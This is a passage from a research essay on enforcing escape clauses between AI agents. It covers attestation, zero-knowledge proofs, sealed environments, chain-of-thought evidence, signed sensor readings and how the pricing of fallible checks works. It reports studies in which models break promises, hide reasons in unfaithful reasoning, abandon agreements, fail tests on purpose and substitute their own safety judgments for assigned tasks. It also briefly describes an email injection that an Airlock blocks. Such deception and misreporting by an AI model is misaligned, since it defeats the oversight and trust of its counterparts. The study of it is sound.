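A payment also reveals how much the exit is worth to the party that pays. Schlegel and Sun (2025) illustrate this in *Conditional Recall* with a customer who wants one unit of a product on each of two days. The customer's value is the same on both days and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller who remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day and, if the customer buys, 0.6 on the second. Customers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 expect the higher price and don't buy on the first day, although the first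 price is below their value. The seller earns 0.45 on average over the two days, while a seller who could not remember would charge 0.5 each day and earn 0.5 on average.

Agent A would have the same reason to hold back if agent B received the payment and could change the price after each use. Agent A's option to prove the emergency limits the harm, because agent B can't charge more than 4 for using the clause without proof. Fixing the price for the life of the agreement removes the problem until renewal.

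### Disclosing only to a committed partner

Conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals its information only to those whose commitments meet a condition, would solve the weak-point problem. A strong country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1 has committed to give it 0.7 of the territory and not to attack the weak point. Country 1 then gets 0.3 and country 2 gets 0.7, compared with the 0.2 and 0.6 they expect from war. Without the inspection, the promise would fail, because a weak country 2 would also claim to be strong.

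The commitment covers both the attack and the terms, so it protects country 2's bargaining position as well as its weak point. Agent A could similarly show its log only to a program that can use it solely to decide whether the clause applies.

This only protects Agent A from harm that Agent B can commit to prevent. Agent B's program can promise not to raise its fee, but it can't promise that nobody will steal its copy of the log. Agent A must also be able to check the commitment. Showing code can be risky too, because a partner may be able to read private information directly from it, as DiGiovanni and Clifton point out. They suggest building agents that can show the code for their strategy separately from their private data.

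Cryptography may remove the need to show the strategy. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* that someone who sets the rules of a sale or auction can commit to them without revealing them. Participants can still check that the hidden rules have certain properties, such as giving them no reason to lie, and that the outcome follows from the rules. Normally this would take a trusted go-between, who could leak the secret, as Goethe's lawyer did when he told a publisher the poet's secret minimum price for a manuscript. The protocol needs no go-between, but it assumes that certain well-studied problems are too hard for any participant to solve, and it leaves a tiny chance of error.

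Conditional disclosure exists as a theorem and a program in pseudocode. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment it requires, and that it was an open question how to build it with machine learning.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Agent A might not need to show the log. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With one, Agent A could prove that its server load was above an agreed threshold without revealing the exact load, the customers or the spare capacity.

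*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a similar system, in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. The agent first sends a commitment, a number that locks in the amount without revealing it. The other side combines this with the public limit to get a commitment to the limit minus the amount. The agent then proves that this difference is not negative. On one ordinary virtual processor, creating the proof takes 6.2 milliseconds and checking it takes 1.0.

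The system also has safeguards that an escape clause would need. Each proof is valid only for the request that prompted it, so agent A couldn't reuse its proof of last month's outage. A separate team sets and signs the limits, because a compromised agent could otherwise register a limit so loose that every claim would pass.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes another tested method, in which an agent proves that its trust rating is above a threshold without revealing the rating. Creating the proof takes about 15 milliseconds, and checking it takes about 14. Such proofs are fast because the statements they prove are simple. Proving that a whole language model ran correctly takes minutes per query, according to *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), and the model's answer may still be false.

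Gopalakrishna's proof has a similar gap. It shows that the locked-in number passes the test, but not that the number came from the real records. Gopalakrishna proposes adding a certificate from secure hardware showing that a particular program read the value, but has tested this only with a mock certifying authority.

Selective proof would let country 2 prove its strength without revealing its weak point, but it would not protect country 2's bargaining position, because country 1 uses that strength to set its offer. Agent A has the same problem. Proving only that a suspension is worth more than 5 hides nothing if agent B already knows that the value is always either 3 or 10. If values vary more widely, proving only that the value is above a threshold hides how far above it is.

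### Sealed environments that forget

Another approach is to show everything to a reviewer that then forgets it. Schlegel and Sun imagine two countries that each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither country can use it in an attack. People can't forget on demand, but a copy of an AI agent can read a log, report whether it proves hardship, and then be deleted.

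The copy needs to run somewhere its owner can't look. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps data secret even from the machine's operator and can produce a certificate, called an attestation, showing which program is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one for the sale of ideas. An inventor may refuse to show an idea to an investor, who could then use it without paying. The inventor can safely disclose it if AI agents negotiate for both sides inside the environment, and the environment deletes everything when they don't reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a similar environment for copies of agents that inspect each other's code.

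The hardware exists, and Schlegel and Sun cite evidence that running language models on Nvidia's version slows them by no more than 7%. They also warn that researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing things like the timing of memory use. Even with a perfect environment, agent B would learn from the result that agent A was in hardship, which may be all it needs to demand better terms at the next renewal.

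The agents also have to trust the environment enough to use it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to play an inventor's agent replying to an investor, and had another model score, from 0 to 1, how much of the invention they disclosed. Telling the models they were in a protected environment raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.45. A successful attestation raised it only to 0.47, with seven models disclosing more and three less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. A failed attestation lowered every model's score, to an average of 0.09.

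The models therefore reacted more consistently to warnings than to reassurance. The experiment did not use a real protected environment, and a low score may reflect general caution rather than distrust. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, though, models that could negotiate in what they were told was a sealed setting formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that negotiated normally.

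Agent A's choice between the sealed environment and the silent exit depends on how likely a leak is. If agent A would lose 4 from a leak and the silent exit costs 3, it should use the environment if it thinks the chance of a leak is below 75%. If it would lose 40, the chance has to be below 7.5%. Showing such a log openly would make no sense, because agent A would lose 40 to gain only 10 from the suspension. Without the option to pay, an agent that didn't trust the environment would have to keep to the agreement despite the emergency or break it.

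## What AI agents can show today: code, reasoning and sensor readings

Agent A can choose between showing a log and paying for a silent exit only if it has a log that could serve as evidence. To prove hardship, it has to show whether the event happened, how much complying would cost it now, and whether it caused the event. It can offer its code, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and its sensor readings for inspection.

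### The code around the model

Most current AI agents run on a large language model, but much of the rest is ordinary software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, divides such an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back and can hold some actions until a person approves them. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services.

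Anyone with the source code can read the harness and the scaffold. Agent B can learn from them which tools agent A has, whether A keeps a log, and whether anything stops A from suspending the service without proof.

The model is a file of numbers, called weights, set by training. No line in it corresponds to a rule such as "suspend when the server is overloaded". Agent B has to run the model on invented emergencies to find out what it would do in a real one, and the results cover only the cases it tries. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, so a test with one wording doesn't reliably predict the result with another. Tools for looking inside models don't yet solve this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of model behavior, found no improvement from such tools on Qwen3-8B, a small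 open model.

Agent A's owner can avoid the problem by writing the escape clause into the harness. If ordinary code checks the log and decides whether the service runs, the model can't suspend the service on a pretext, and agent B only has to read that code.

### Attestation

Agent B also needs to know that agent A is running the code it has shown. Hardware attestation can establish this in three steps:

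1. When a protected environment starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if any character of the software changes.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint, together with a random number that agent B has just sent, using a key that only the chip holds. The random number stops agent A from reusing an old certificate.
3. Agent B checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. It then compares the fingerprint with the one it gets by building the published code itself.

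Applied to a model's weights, the same method can prove that agent A is running the model agent B tested last week, but not how that model will behave today.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, explain why such proof matters. Some methods for getting AI agents to cooperate assume that each agent knows the other's weights, but an agent could report false ones, and a go-between hired to vouch for them could take a bribe. Cryptographic proof removes the need for a go-between, but in 2023 it could handle only networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. Attestation slows them much less, but it requires trust in the chip and its manufacturer.

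Attestation also doesn't verify the program's inputs. If the harness opens the clause when the server load passes 90%, it will do so whenever it receives the number 95, whether the server is overloaded or someone typed the number in. And attestation doesn't rule out that agent A's owner is running a second program elsewhere, such as one that overloads the server.

### Language models that read and write strategies

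Reading the code helps only if agent B understands it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Agent B would make much the same prediction about agent A's program in ordinary periods.

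The researchers removed the comments and masked the class names so that models couldn't recognize a famous strategy by its label. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on the masked programs and 84% on the hardest version. Disguising the names made little difference across models, which suggests that the models follow the code's logic. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

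Even 88% accuracy means a mistake on about one program in eight, which is a lot when a mistake means trusting a cheat. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Agent B could also run the program, which is how the researchers established the right answers. One run is enough if the program's behavior is fixed, but if the program makes random choices, one run shows only one possible outcome.

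In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Each run had ten stages. In every stage, each agent wrote a program that played a ten-round game and could read the opponent's code while playing. Between stages, the agents could study each other's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs played the Prisoners' Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

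The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outperform them. Agents with honest instructions lost a moderate amount to the other types. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and then came to rely on the history of play. The agents still kept adapting, and a language model acting as judge found that only 9.9% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

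Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents took over. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a population of honest agents could be stable, and so could a population of deceptive agents.

Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that programs that ignore each other's code and play an equilibrium of the original game also form a program equilibrium. In the example, agent A could always suspend and agent B could always cut access, and neither owner would gain by being the only one to switch programs.

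The experiment covers two simple two-player games with perfect transparency. The models' training data may also have included strategies for the Prisoners' Dilemma. None of the programs faced an opponent with a private emergency, so the results don't show whether language models can write or recognize an honest escape clause.

### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to hold an agent to an agreement without examining its model. The parties write the agreement in a formal language. The agent then works inside an Airlock, a sealed environment that holds any money, documents and credentials the agreement covers. Both parties check this environment by attestation.

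To use a tool, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract in every case the tool's description allows. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is easy, so the agent finds the proof and the parties have to trust only the checker.

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The budget is 2,000 euros, every hotel must be rated at least 7 out of 10, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee.

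The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. A language model that both sides chose in advance rates the hotel 5, and gives the same rating when asked again. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock blocks this without needing to recognize the email as an attack. Once the hotels and the visa are in place, the agent proves this and the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

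Agent B has a reason to reject even valid proof, and automatic release would solve this problem because an Airlock wouldn't need agent B's approval. But an Airlock can only block actions or take its own, so it can't force agent A to provide a service. It could instead hold a deposit from agent A and pay part of it to agent B after each missed delivery, unless its records showed the agreed emergency. Ciliberto and colleagues mention such deposits and automatic refunds but leave their design open.

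The paper's guarantee holds for any agent, including a malicious one, and its theorems have been checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The system has not been tested in practical use. It is still unclear whether agents can find the proofs in time, what the system costs, and whether the formal contract matches what the parties meant. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract.

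The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the Airlock's tool descriptions cover every way the agent can act and that the Airlock's records describe the world correctly. The second assumption is the difficult one for an escape clause, because whether agent A is in hardship is a fact about the world.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Agent A's code shows how it responds to an emergency, and its written reasoning might show why it suspended the service today. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If agent A wrote that the server was fine but the service was a nuisance to provide, agent B could reject the claim. If agent A instead wrote out what complying would cost, agent B would learn something it couldn't get from a log of events.

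This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states this as a condition that the prompt must influence the answer only through the written reasoning. A common test adds a misleading hint to a question. In a typical failure, the model switches its answer to match the hint, but its reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

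When reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it in their reasoning less than 20% of the time, according to a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that the rate depends on how the cue reaches the model.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* describes models that answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Its own method for testing explanations also revealed reasoning that left out important parts of a decision.

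Models differ in what their reasoning leaves out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined three models that sometimes departed from the task in their instructions. In its reasoning, GPT-4o mostly discussed document structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had assessed safety instead of doing its task, and a reader could notice this only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction. DeepSeek's model made such substitutions in 5.3% of cases, and in 14.6% when the researchers removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Agent B would therefore need to see agent A's instructions as well as its reasoning.

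More encouragingly, models in the same study that reasoned explicitly towards doing the task as instructed almost always did it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Adding up the cost of an outage across many customers might require such reasoning, whereas choosing an excuse probably doesn't. But the paper also cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

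Written reasoning is therefore better for exposing a false claim of emergency than for proving a true one. If agent A's reasoning states that there is no emergency, agent B has good grounds to refuse. If it describes an emergency, agent B learns little, because the text may omit the real reason for using the escape clause. Attestation can prove that the agreed model, not agent A's owner, wrote the text, but it can't ensure that the text is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Even a faithful account shows only what the model believed, which may be false if its log was wrong.

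### Signed readings

A sensor reading can show that something happened outside the agent. A manufacturer can give the sensor a secret key for signing each reading along with the time. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this sensor produced the reading and that nobody has changed it since.

Readings often pass through other programs that average, convert or summarize them. In a provenance record of these steps, each program signs a note of what it received, what it did and what it passed on, and includes a fingerprint of the previous note. A reviewer can then trace the figure in agent A's claim back to the original device. If a step is missing or altered, the fingerprints won't match.

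Signatures and provenance prove where a number came from, but not that it accurately describes the world. A signed reading from a thermometer next to a heater will be too high for the rest of the room. Sun and colleagues point out that even a credible commitment may rest on inputs that don't reflect the true state of the world. Ciliberto and colleagues define a formal condition called fidelity, which a record meets if it stays a valid description of the world for as long as the contract relies on it.

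It is easier to prove a claim about the past than one about the present. "The meter reported a load of 97% at nine o'clock" stays true, but "The server is overloaded" can become false a minute later. A clause that lets agent A suspend the service only while the hardship lasts depends on claims about the present, so it needs fresh readings. The Airlock handles this by rereading its records after every operation and letting each proof expire after a set number of steps.

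It also matters who controls the sensor. A meter inside agent A's own server is weaker evidence than the outside storm measurements in Grenada's hurricane clause, even if the meter signs every reading. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each condition they can't prove, or agree to accept the risk. In the example, the hosting company could be responsible for the meter.

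A reading still doesn't measure hardship, since the server may be at 97% when agent A has only one unimportant customer. The parties could agree in advance on what each reading is worth, or let an expert judge the cost, as with the hotel ratings. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a party can sway such an expert by how it presents its evidence, so they suggest limiting repeated requests and testing the expert on difficult cases first.

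### Promises that agents keep and abandon

Agents that can't prove much might still rely on each other's word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine leading models kept their word in six standard games. Each model publicly announced an action and could then privately choose another. The models broke their word in about 56.6% of the scenarios. Most of them did so without showing in their written output that they were breaking a promise, so here too agent B would often have had no warning from reading the reasoning.

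Each of these games lasted a single round, so breaking a promise had no later consequences. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models play for ten rounds and recorded a private plan before each public announcement. When an agent broke its word, it had usually planned to. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of the broken promises were already in the private plan. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another, so a good record in one setting is weak evidence of honesty in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which created payoff gaps from the first round.

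Agents also abandon agreements when they don't appear to be planning to deceive. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents divide a shared pool of resources between private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before buying, and if their combined requests exceeded the pool, both got nothing. Over 720 games of four rounds, a language model judge found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of rounds. The share was 41.7% in rounds where the agents overdrew the pool and about one in eight in the other rounds.

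In some of these cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new one without referring to its proposal. In others, the agent went back to a plan with a higher payoff for itself. Yao and colleagues then gave both agents full details of each other's projects. In the pair of models they tested, this reduced overdrawing from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, so the exact rates are uncertain.

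More information about agent A's situation may therefore not make the agent keep its promises. An agent that loses track of an agreement needs something to hold it to the terms, and a few lines of code in the harness could do that.

Readable code would also help an agent spot promises another agent can't keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents whose promises rely on abilities their deployment doesn't give them. Agent A might promise to resume the service tomorrow when it has no memory that lasts until then and no way to schedule a task. Agent B couldn't tell this from the promise, but could find out by reading A's scaffold.

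Agent B can also release agent A from a promise, which would make an escape clause unnecessary on that occasion. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that the right to do this should depend on a person's standing in the commitment, not on rank, so a manager who isn't party to the agreement shouldn't be able to excuse agent A. The study tested agents only in a synthetic workplace with scripted messages, where only the person owed the promise replied.

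### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. Six models, each told to maximize its own points, played four games in which each player gains by letting the others cooperate. The researchers scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

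| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The models play once | 0.07 |
| Reputation | Partners change, but each player sees the others' past actions | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party with a published rule act for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 |

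Rosendorff and Milner's trade game relies on repetition. Mediation resembles a program whose rule both owners can read. Contracts provide compensation, because whatever one player pays, another receives. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in theory, so differences in results come from how well the models use them. When they simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored at least 0.99.

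The result gives some support to a price that agent A pays to agent B, since that payment also depends only on what agent A does. But the game enforced every contract that the players accepted, while real agents would have to arrange enforcement themselves. No player had a private emergency, so the experiment tests whether payments keep agents to an agreement, not whether they separate real emergencies from false claims. The weaker models also had trouble with contracts in an additional coordination game, and the study left games between programs that read each other to future work.

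### Three kinds of evidence and three questions

A claim of hardship can combine code, reasoning and sensor readings, and each covers a different part of what agent B needs to know.

| What agent A shows | Did the event happen? | How much does compliance cost now? | Who caused the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with attestation | No evidence. The code shows only how agent A responds when its records report an event. | The code can contain the formula for the cost, but can't show that the inputs are right. | The code can show that this program had no means of causing the event, but not that no other program or person did. |
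| Written reasoning | Faithful reasoning shows what the model took to have happened. | The reasoning may include an estimate, but can leave out what drove the decision. | An admission is strong evidence against agent A, while silence proves little. |
| Signed sensor readings | Good evidence, if the sensor is accurate, well placed and outside agent A's control. | No direct evidence, unless the parties have agreed on what each reading is worth. | Little evidence, unless other records trace the event to its source. |

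## Weak or forged evidence and the price that remains

The evidence that AI agents can offer today is fallible, so agent B will accept some false claims and refuse some true ones. In the earlier examples, agent B could either check claims perfectly, which made the exit price unnecessary, or not check them at all, which set the price at 3. With a fallible check, the agents still need an exit price after using the available evidence, called the residual price.

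### Catching some false claims

Suppose agent A claims hardship in an ordinary period. With probability *q*, agent B's check exposes the claim, and agent B refuses the suspension and fines agent A an amount *F*. Otherwise the claim succeeds, and agent A gains 3 and pays the exit price *k*. A false claim isn't worth making if

(1 − *q*)(3 − *k*) − *qF* ≤ 0, which means *k* ≥ 3 − *qF*/(1 − *q*).

Without a fine, the price has to stay at 3 even if the check exposes 99 false claims in 100. Agent A loses nothing when a claim is refused. If the price were 2, the one false claim in 100 that passed would still gain it 1, so it would have reason to make one in every ordinary period.

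With a fine, the price falls as the check exposes more false claims. If *F* is 2, the price is 2.14 when the check exposes 30% of them and zero when it exposes 60%. In general, the price reaches zero at *q* = 3/(3 + *F*), the same threshold as for random audits. Agent A responds only to its overall chance of getting caught, so a perfect audit of 30% of claims deters it as much as a check of every claim that misses 70% of the false ones.

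The agents can also charge a fee on every claim, whether or not agent B grants it. Agent A then gains 3 with probability 1 − *q*, so a fee of 3(1 − *q*) is enough to cancel the expected gain. The table compares the options, and its last column shows the fine that would let the agents drop the price.

| False claims exposed | Price on successful claims, no fine | Price on successful claims, fine of 2 | Fee on every claim, no fine | Fine needed if the price is zero |
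|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | No fine is enough |
| 30% | 3 | 2.14 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 60% | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

If the check never refuses a real emergency, honest claimants never pay the fine for refused claims, so the fine wastes nothing. When the check exposes 60% of false claims, the escape clause is worth 0.5 per period with a fine of 2, 0.38 with a fee on every claim, and 0.2 with a price on successful claims alone.

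*Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) studies the same trade-off for auctions and other procedures with many participants. In an obviously strategyproof procedure, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying, so nobody has to predict what the others will do. The designer can calculate how reliable the checks must be for the fines available, or the smallest fines that work for a given reliability. If the fines are large enough, the average number of participants the designer has to check stays constant however many take part. This requires a limit on how much any participant can gain. Likewise, if agent A's temptation had no upper limit, no finite fine would deter it when the check is fallible.

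### Refusing real emergencies

A check can also wrongly reject an honest claim. Suppose agent B refuses one honest claim in ten, fines the claimant 2 for each refusal, and charges no exit price. When agent A's claim is refused, it has to comply through the emergency. Out of ten emergencies, nine produce the joint gain of 5 and the tenth produces only the fine, so the clause is worth 0.43 a period instead of 0.5. The missed emergency accounts for 0.05 of the loss, and the fine, which neither agent receives, accounts for 0.02. Paying the fine to agent B would save the 0.02, but it would also give agent B a reason to refuse genuine claims.

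A price usually costs honest claimants more than a fine, even though these mistakes make the fine look harsher. Honest claimants pay the price whenever agent B believes them and the fine only when it refuses them. According to the formula, raising the fine and lowering the price leaves them better off whenever the check refuses false claims more often than true ones, as any useful check does.

Some checks are too inaccurate to use. Suppose the fine can't exceed 2 and the check exposes 30% of false claims but also refuses 20% of honest ones. The price then has to be 2.14, and the clause is worth about 0.19, slightly less than the 0.2 it yields when agents burn 3 and there is no check.

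Appeals can reverse many of the wrongful refusals. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) study a decision-maker who has a noisy signal about a claimant, can verify the claim at a cost, and can't use payments. In their best rule, the claimant gets what he wants if the signal is above a cutoff. Below the cutoff, he is refused unless he appeals, and the decision-maker fully verifies every appeal.

In the example, agent B could run its cheap check on every claim and order a perfect audit, at a cost of 1, whenever agent A appeals. If agent A wins, it suspends and gets its fine back. A false claimant has no reason to appeal, because the audit would expose it. The clause is then worth 0.49, because the agents pay for an audit in only one emergency in ten. If no perfect audit exists, agent A could pay 3 after a refusal and suspend anyway, which lowers the clause's value to 0.45. Only honest claimants whom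 the check wrongly rejected would then pay this exit price.

### The cost of a forgery

The analysis so far assumes that making a false claim costs agent A nothing. Often, though, A must first forge evidence, such as a log entry, a signature or a meter reading. If a forgery costs *m* and always works, a false claim gains A 3 − *m* − *k*, so the price need only be 3 − *m*. If a forgery costs 3 or more, no price is needed.

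The cost of forging evidence deters agent A just as an exit price does, because both reduce what A keeps from a false claim. But honest claimants also have to pay the exit price, whereas nobody incurs the cost of forging if it succeeds as a deterrent. It is therefore better to deter false claims by making a record harder to fake than by burning money, as long as honest parties don't have to spend as much to produce the record.

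Suppose agent A must pay an amount *e* to prove a real emergency, such as the cost of an outside inspector's signature. Each honest claim then wastes *e* plus the remaining price of 3 − *m*, where *m* is the cost of faking the proof. The total is less than 3 only if *e* is less than *m*. If the signature costs 1 to get honestly and 2.5 by fraud, the price falls to 0.5 and the clause is worth 0.35 a period. If it costs 2.5 either way, each honest claim still wastes 3, and the clause is worth 0.2 again.

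Security measures that run all the time must cost less per period, because the agents pay for them in the nine ordinary periods as well as in the emergency. A meter that made forgery impossible would save the 3 that agent A burns once every ten periods, so it is worth having only if it costs less than 0.3 a period.

A forger may also be able to use the same trick repeatedly. If agent A gains 3 from each false claim and can steal the meter's signing key for 30, it can then fake as many readings as it likes. Over an agreement of 100 periods, about 90 of them ordinary, the theft costs A only 0.33 per false claim, so the price has to be about 2.67 to remove the gain. Changing the key every ten periods would raise the cost of forgery to more than 3 per false claim, and the price could be zero.

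Forgery costs also make a fallible check useful without a fine. If the check exposes forgeries with probability *q*, the residual price is

*k* ≥ 3 − (*qF* + *m*)/(1 − *q*).

If there is no fine, forging costs 1, and the check has a 50% chance of detecting a forgery, the price is 1. If forging were free, the price would be 3 with the same check. Agent A spends *m* before it knows whether the forgery will work, so a caught forger loses *m* even without a fine.

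Making the request for evidence unpredictable can have the same effect. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) considers a tester who has two tests, can choose at random which comes first, and can keep the choice secret. In the example, suppose agent B could ask for either the server log or the hosting company's record, and each costs agent A 2 to fake. If agent A knows which one agent B will ask for, it can fake that one and gain 3 − 2 = 1, so the price has to be 1. If agent B picks at random after the claim, faking one record costs 2 and brings in 1.5 on average, while faking both costs 4 and brings in 3. Agent A loses 0.5 by faking one and 1 by faking both, so the clause can be free, and an honest agent A shows only one record.

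The same paper distinguishes a candidate who fakes attributes for a test from one who really acquires them. Agent A would be like the second candidate if it overloaded its own server. Its log would be genuine, so the cost of forgery would no longer protect agent B.

### Choosing what to test

Agent B can often choose between several kinds of evidence. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) models this choice. A claimant says what type he is, the principal gives him a pass-or-fail test, and each type has its own probability of passing. The claimant can also fail on purpose without the principal being able to tell.

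When one type of agent always passes a test and another always fails it, the principal can reserve a benefit for agents that pass, but not for agents that fail, because any agent can fail on purpose. If an escape clause opened whenever agent A failed a performance test, for example, agent A could open it at any time by responding slowly to requests. The test has to require something that only an agent in hardship can produce, such as a log of an outage.

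The problem is particularly relevant to AI agents. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) uses a one-sided form of imitation from earlier work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris. A capable agent can pass for a less capable one by holding back, but a less capable agent can't necessarily fake abilities it lacks. Agents that claim hardship are often claiming that they can't do something, which is easier to fake. Tian's model also includes a term for the effect of partial verification. This term disappears when verification rules out none of the claims the agent is tempted to make. In the example, evidence that separated severe hardships from mild ones would not lower the price, because the price has to deter only agents in ordinary periods.

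Ball and Kattwinkel also consider one test better than another at identifying a given type if its results can be converted into results on the other test so that the given type does equally well and every other type does no better. If each type has a best test in this sense, the principal loses nothing by always giving each claimant the best test for the type they claim to be.

That condition can easily fail. Suppose a lenient test passes 90% of real emergencies and 40% of false ones, while a strict test passes 60% and 10%. Neither is better in Ball and Kattwinkel's sense, so the choice depends on the stakes. If the only deterrent is a fee on every claim, the fee must be 1.2 with the lenient test and 0.3 with the strict one. The clause is then worth 0.33 with the lenient test and 0.27 with the strict one. If agent A gained only 7.5 from suspending in an emergency, the joint gain would halve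 to 2.5. The strict test would then be slightly better, making the clause worth 0.12 instead of 0.105.

Ball and Kattwinkel apply the model to a seller and find that prices change smoothly with the quality of verification. Suppose one group of buyers values a product at 10, another values it at 6, and the seller wants to sell to both. Without verification, everyone pays 6. If the seller detects half of the high-value buyers who pose as low-value ones and refuses to sell to them, it can charge the high-value group 8. With perfect detection, it can charge that group 10.

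Without a fine, agent A's price in the example stays at 3 however much the check improves. A buyer who is caught lying, by contrast, loses a product he could have bought honestly, so refusal works as a fine. For detection to matter, agent A must also have something to lose, such as the database access in the program version of the example. Access is worth 6 to agent A, so if agent B cuts it off for one period after each claim exposed as false, a check that catches one false claim in three is enough to make the clause free.

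### Degrees of hardship and degrees of forgery

Some evidence can be exaggerated by degrees. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies two people who share a risk. One has a fixed income, and the other has a varying income that both can observe but that he can falsify at a cost. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that leaves him no reason to falsify sets a payment that stays the same over the lowest range of incomes, then rises with income by less than one for one.

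The response has to be muted to remove the incentive to lie. If hiding 1 of income costs someone 0.4, a contract that takes an extra 1 for every extra 1 he reports lets him gain 0.6 by hiding it, while a contract that takes 0.4 leaves him no gain. The same holds if agent B lets agent A cut its service in proportion to the severity of the emergency. Suppose each extra step of reported severity brings agent A relief worth 1, and exaggerating by one step costs it 0.4. Agent B can remove the incentive to exaggerate by limiting the extra relief to 0.4 a step, or by granting it in full and charging a residual price of 0.6 for each step.

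*Test Design under Falsification*, by Skreta and Perez-Richet, studies how to design a test when an agent can falsify the data, actions or reports that go into it. A tester can respond by raising the pass mark. Suppose a server load of 90% or more means hardship, ordinary loads go up to 90%, and each point agent A adds to the reading costs it 0.5. With a pass mark of 90, an ordinary server at 89% can fake a pass for 0.5. With a pass mark of 96, faking a pass from an ordinary load costs at least 3, so it is no longer worthwhile.

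The higher mark also fails some agents in real hardship. An agent with a true load of 92%, for example, pays 2 to inflate its reading and gets its suspension. If loads in emergencies are spread evenly between 90% and 100%, agents in real hardship spend an average of 0.9 per emergency on such forgeries, and the clause is worth 0.41. Lacker and Weinberg likewise note that the best contract may in general involve some falsification.

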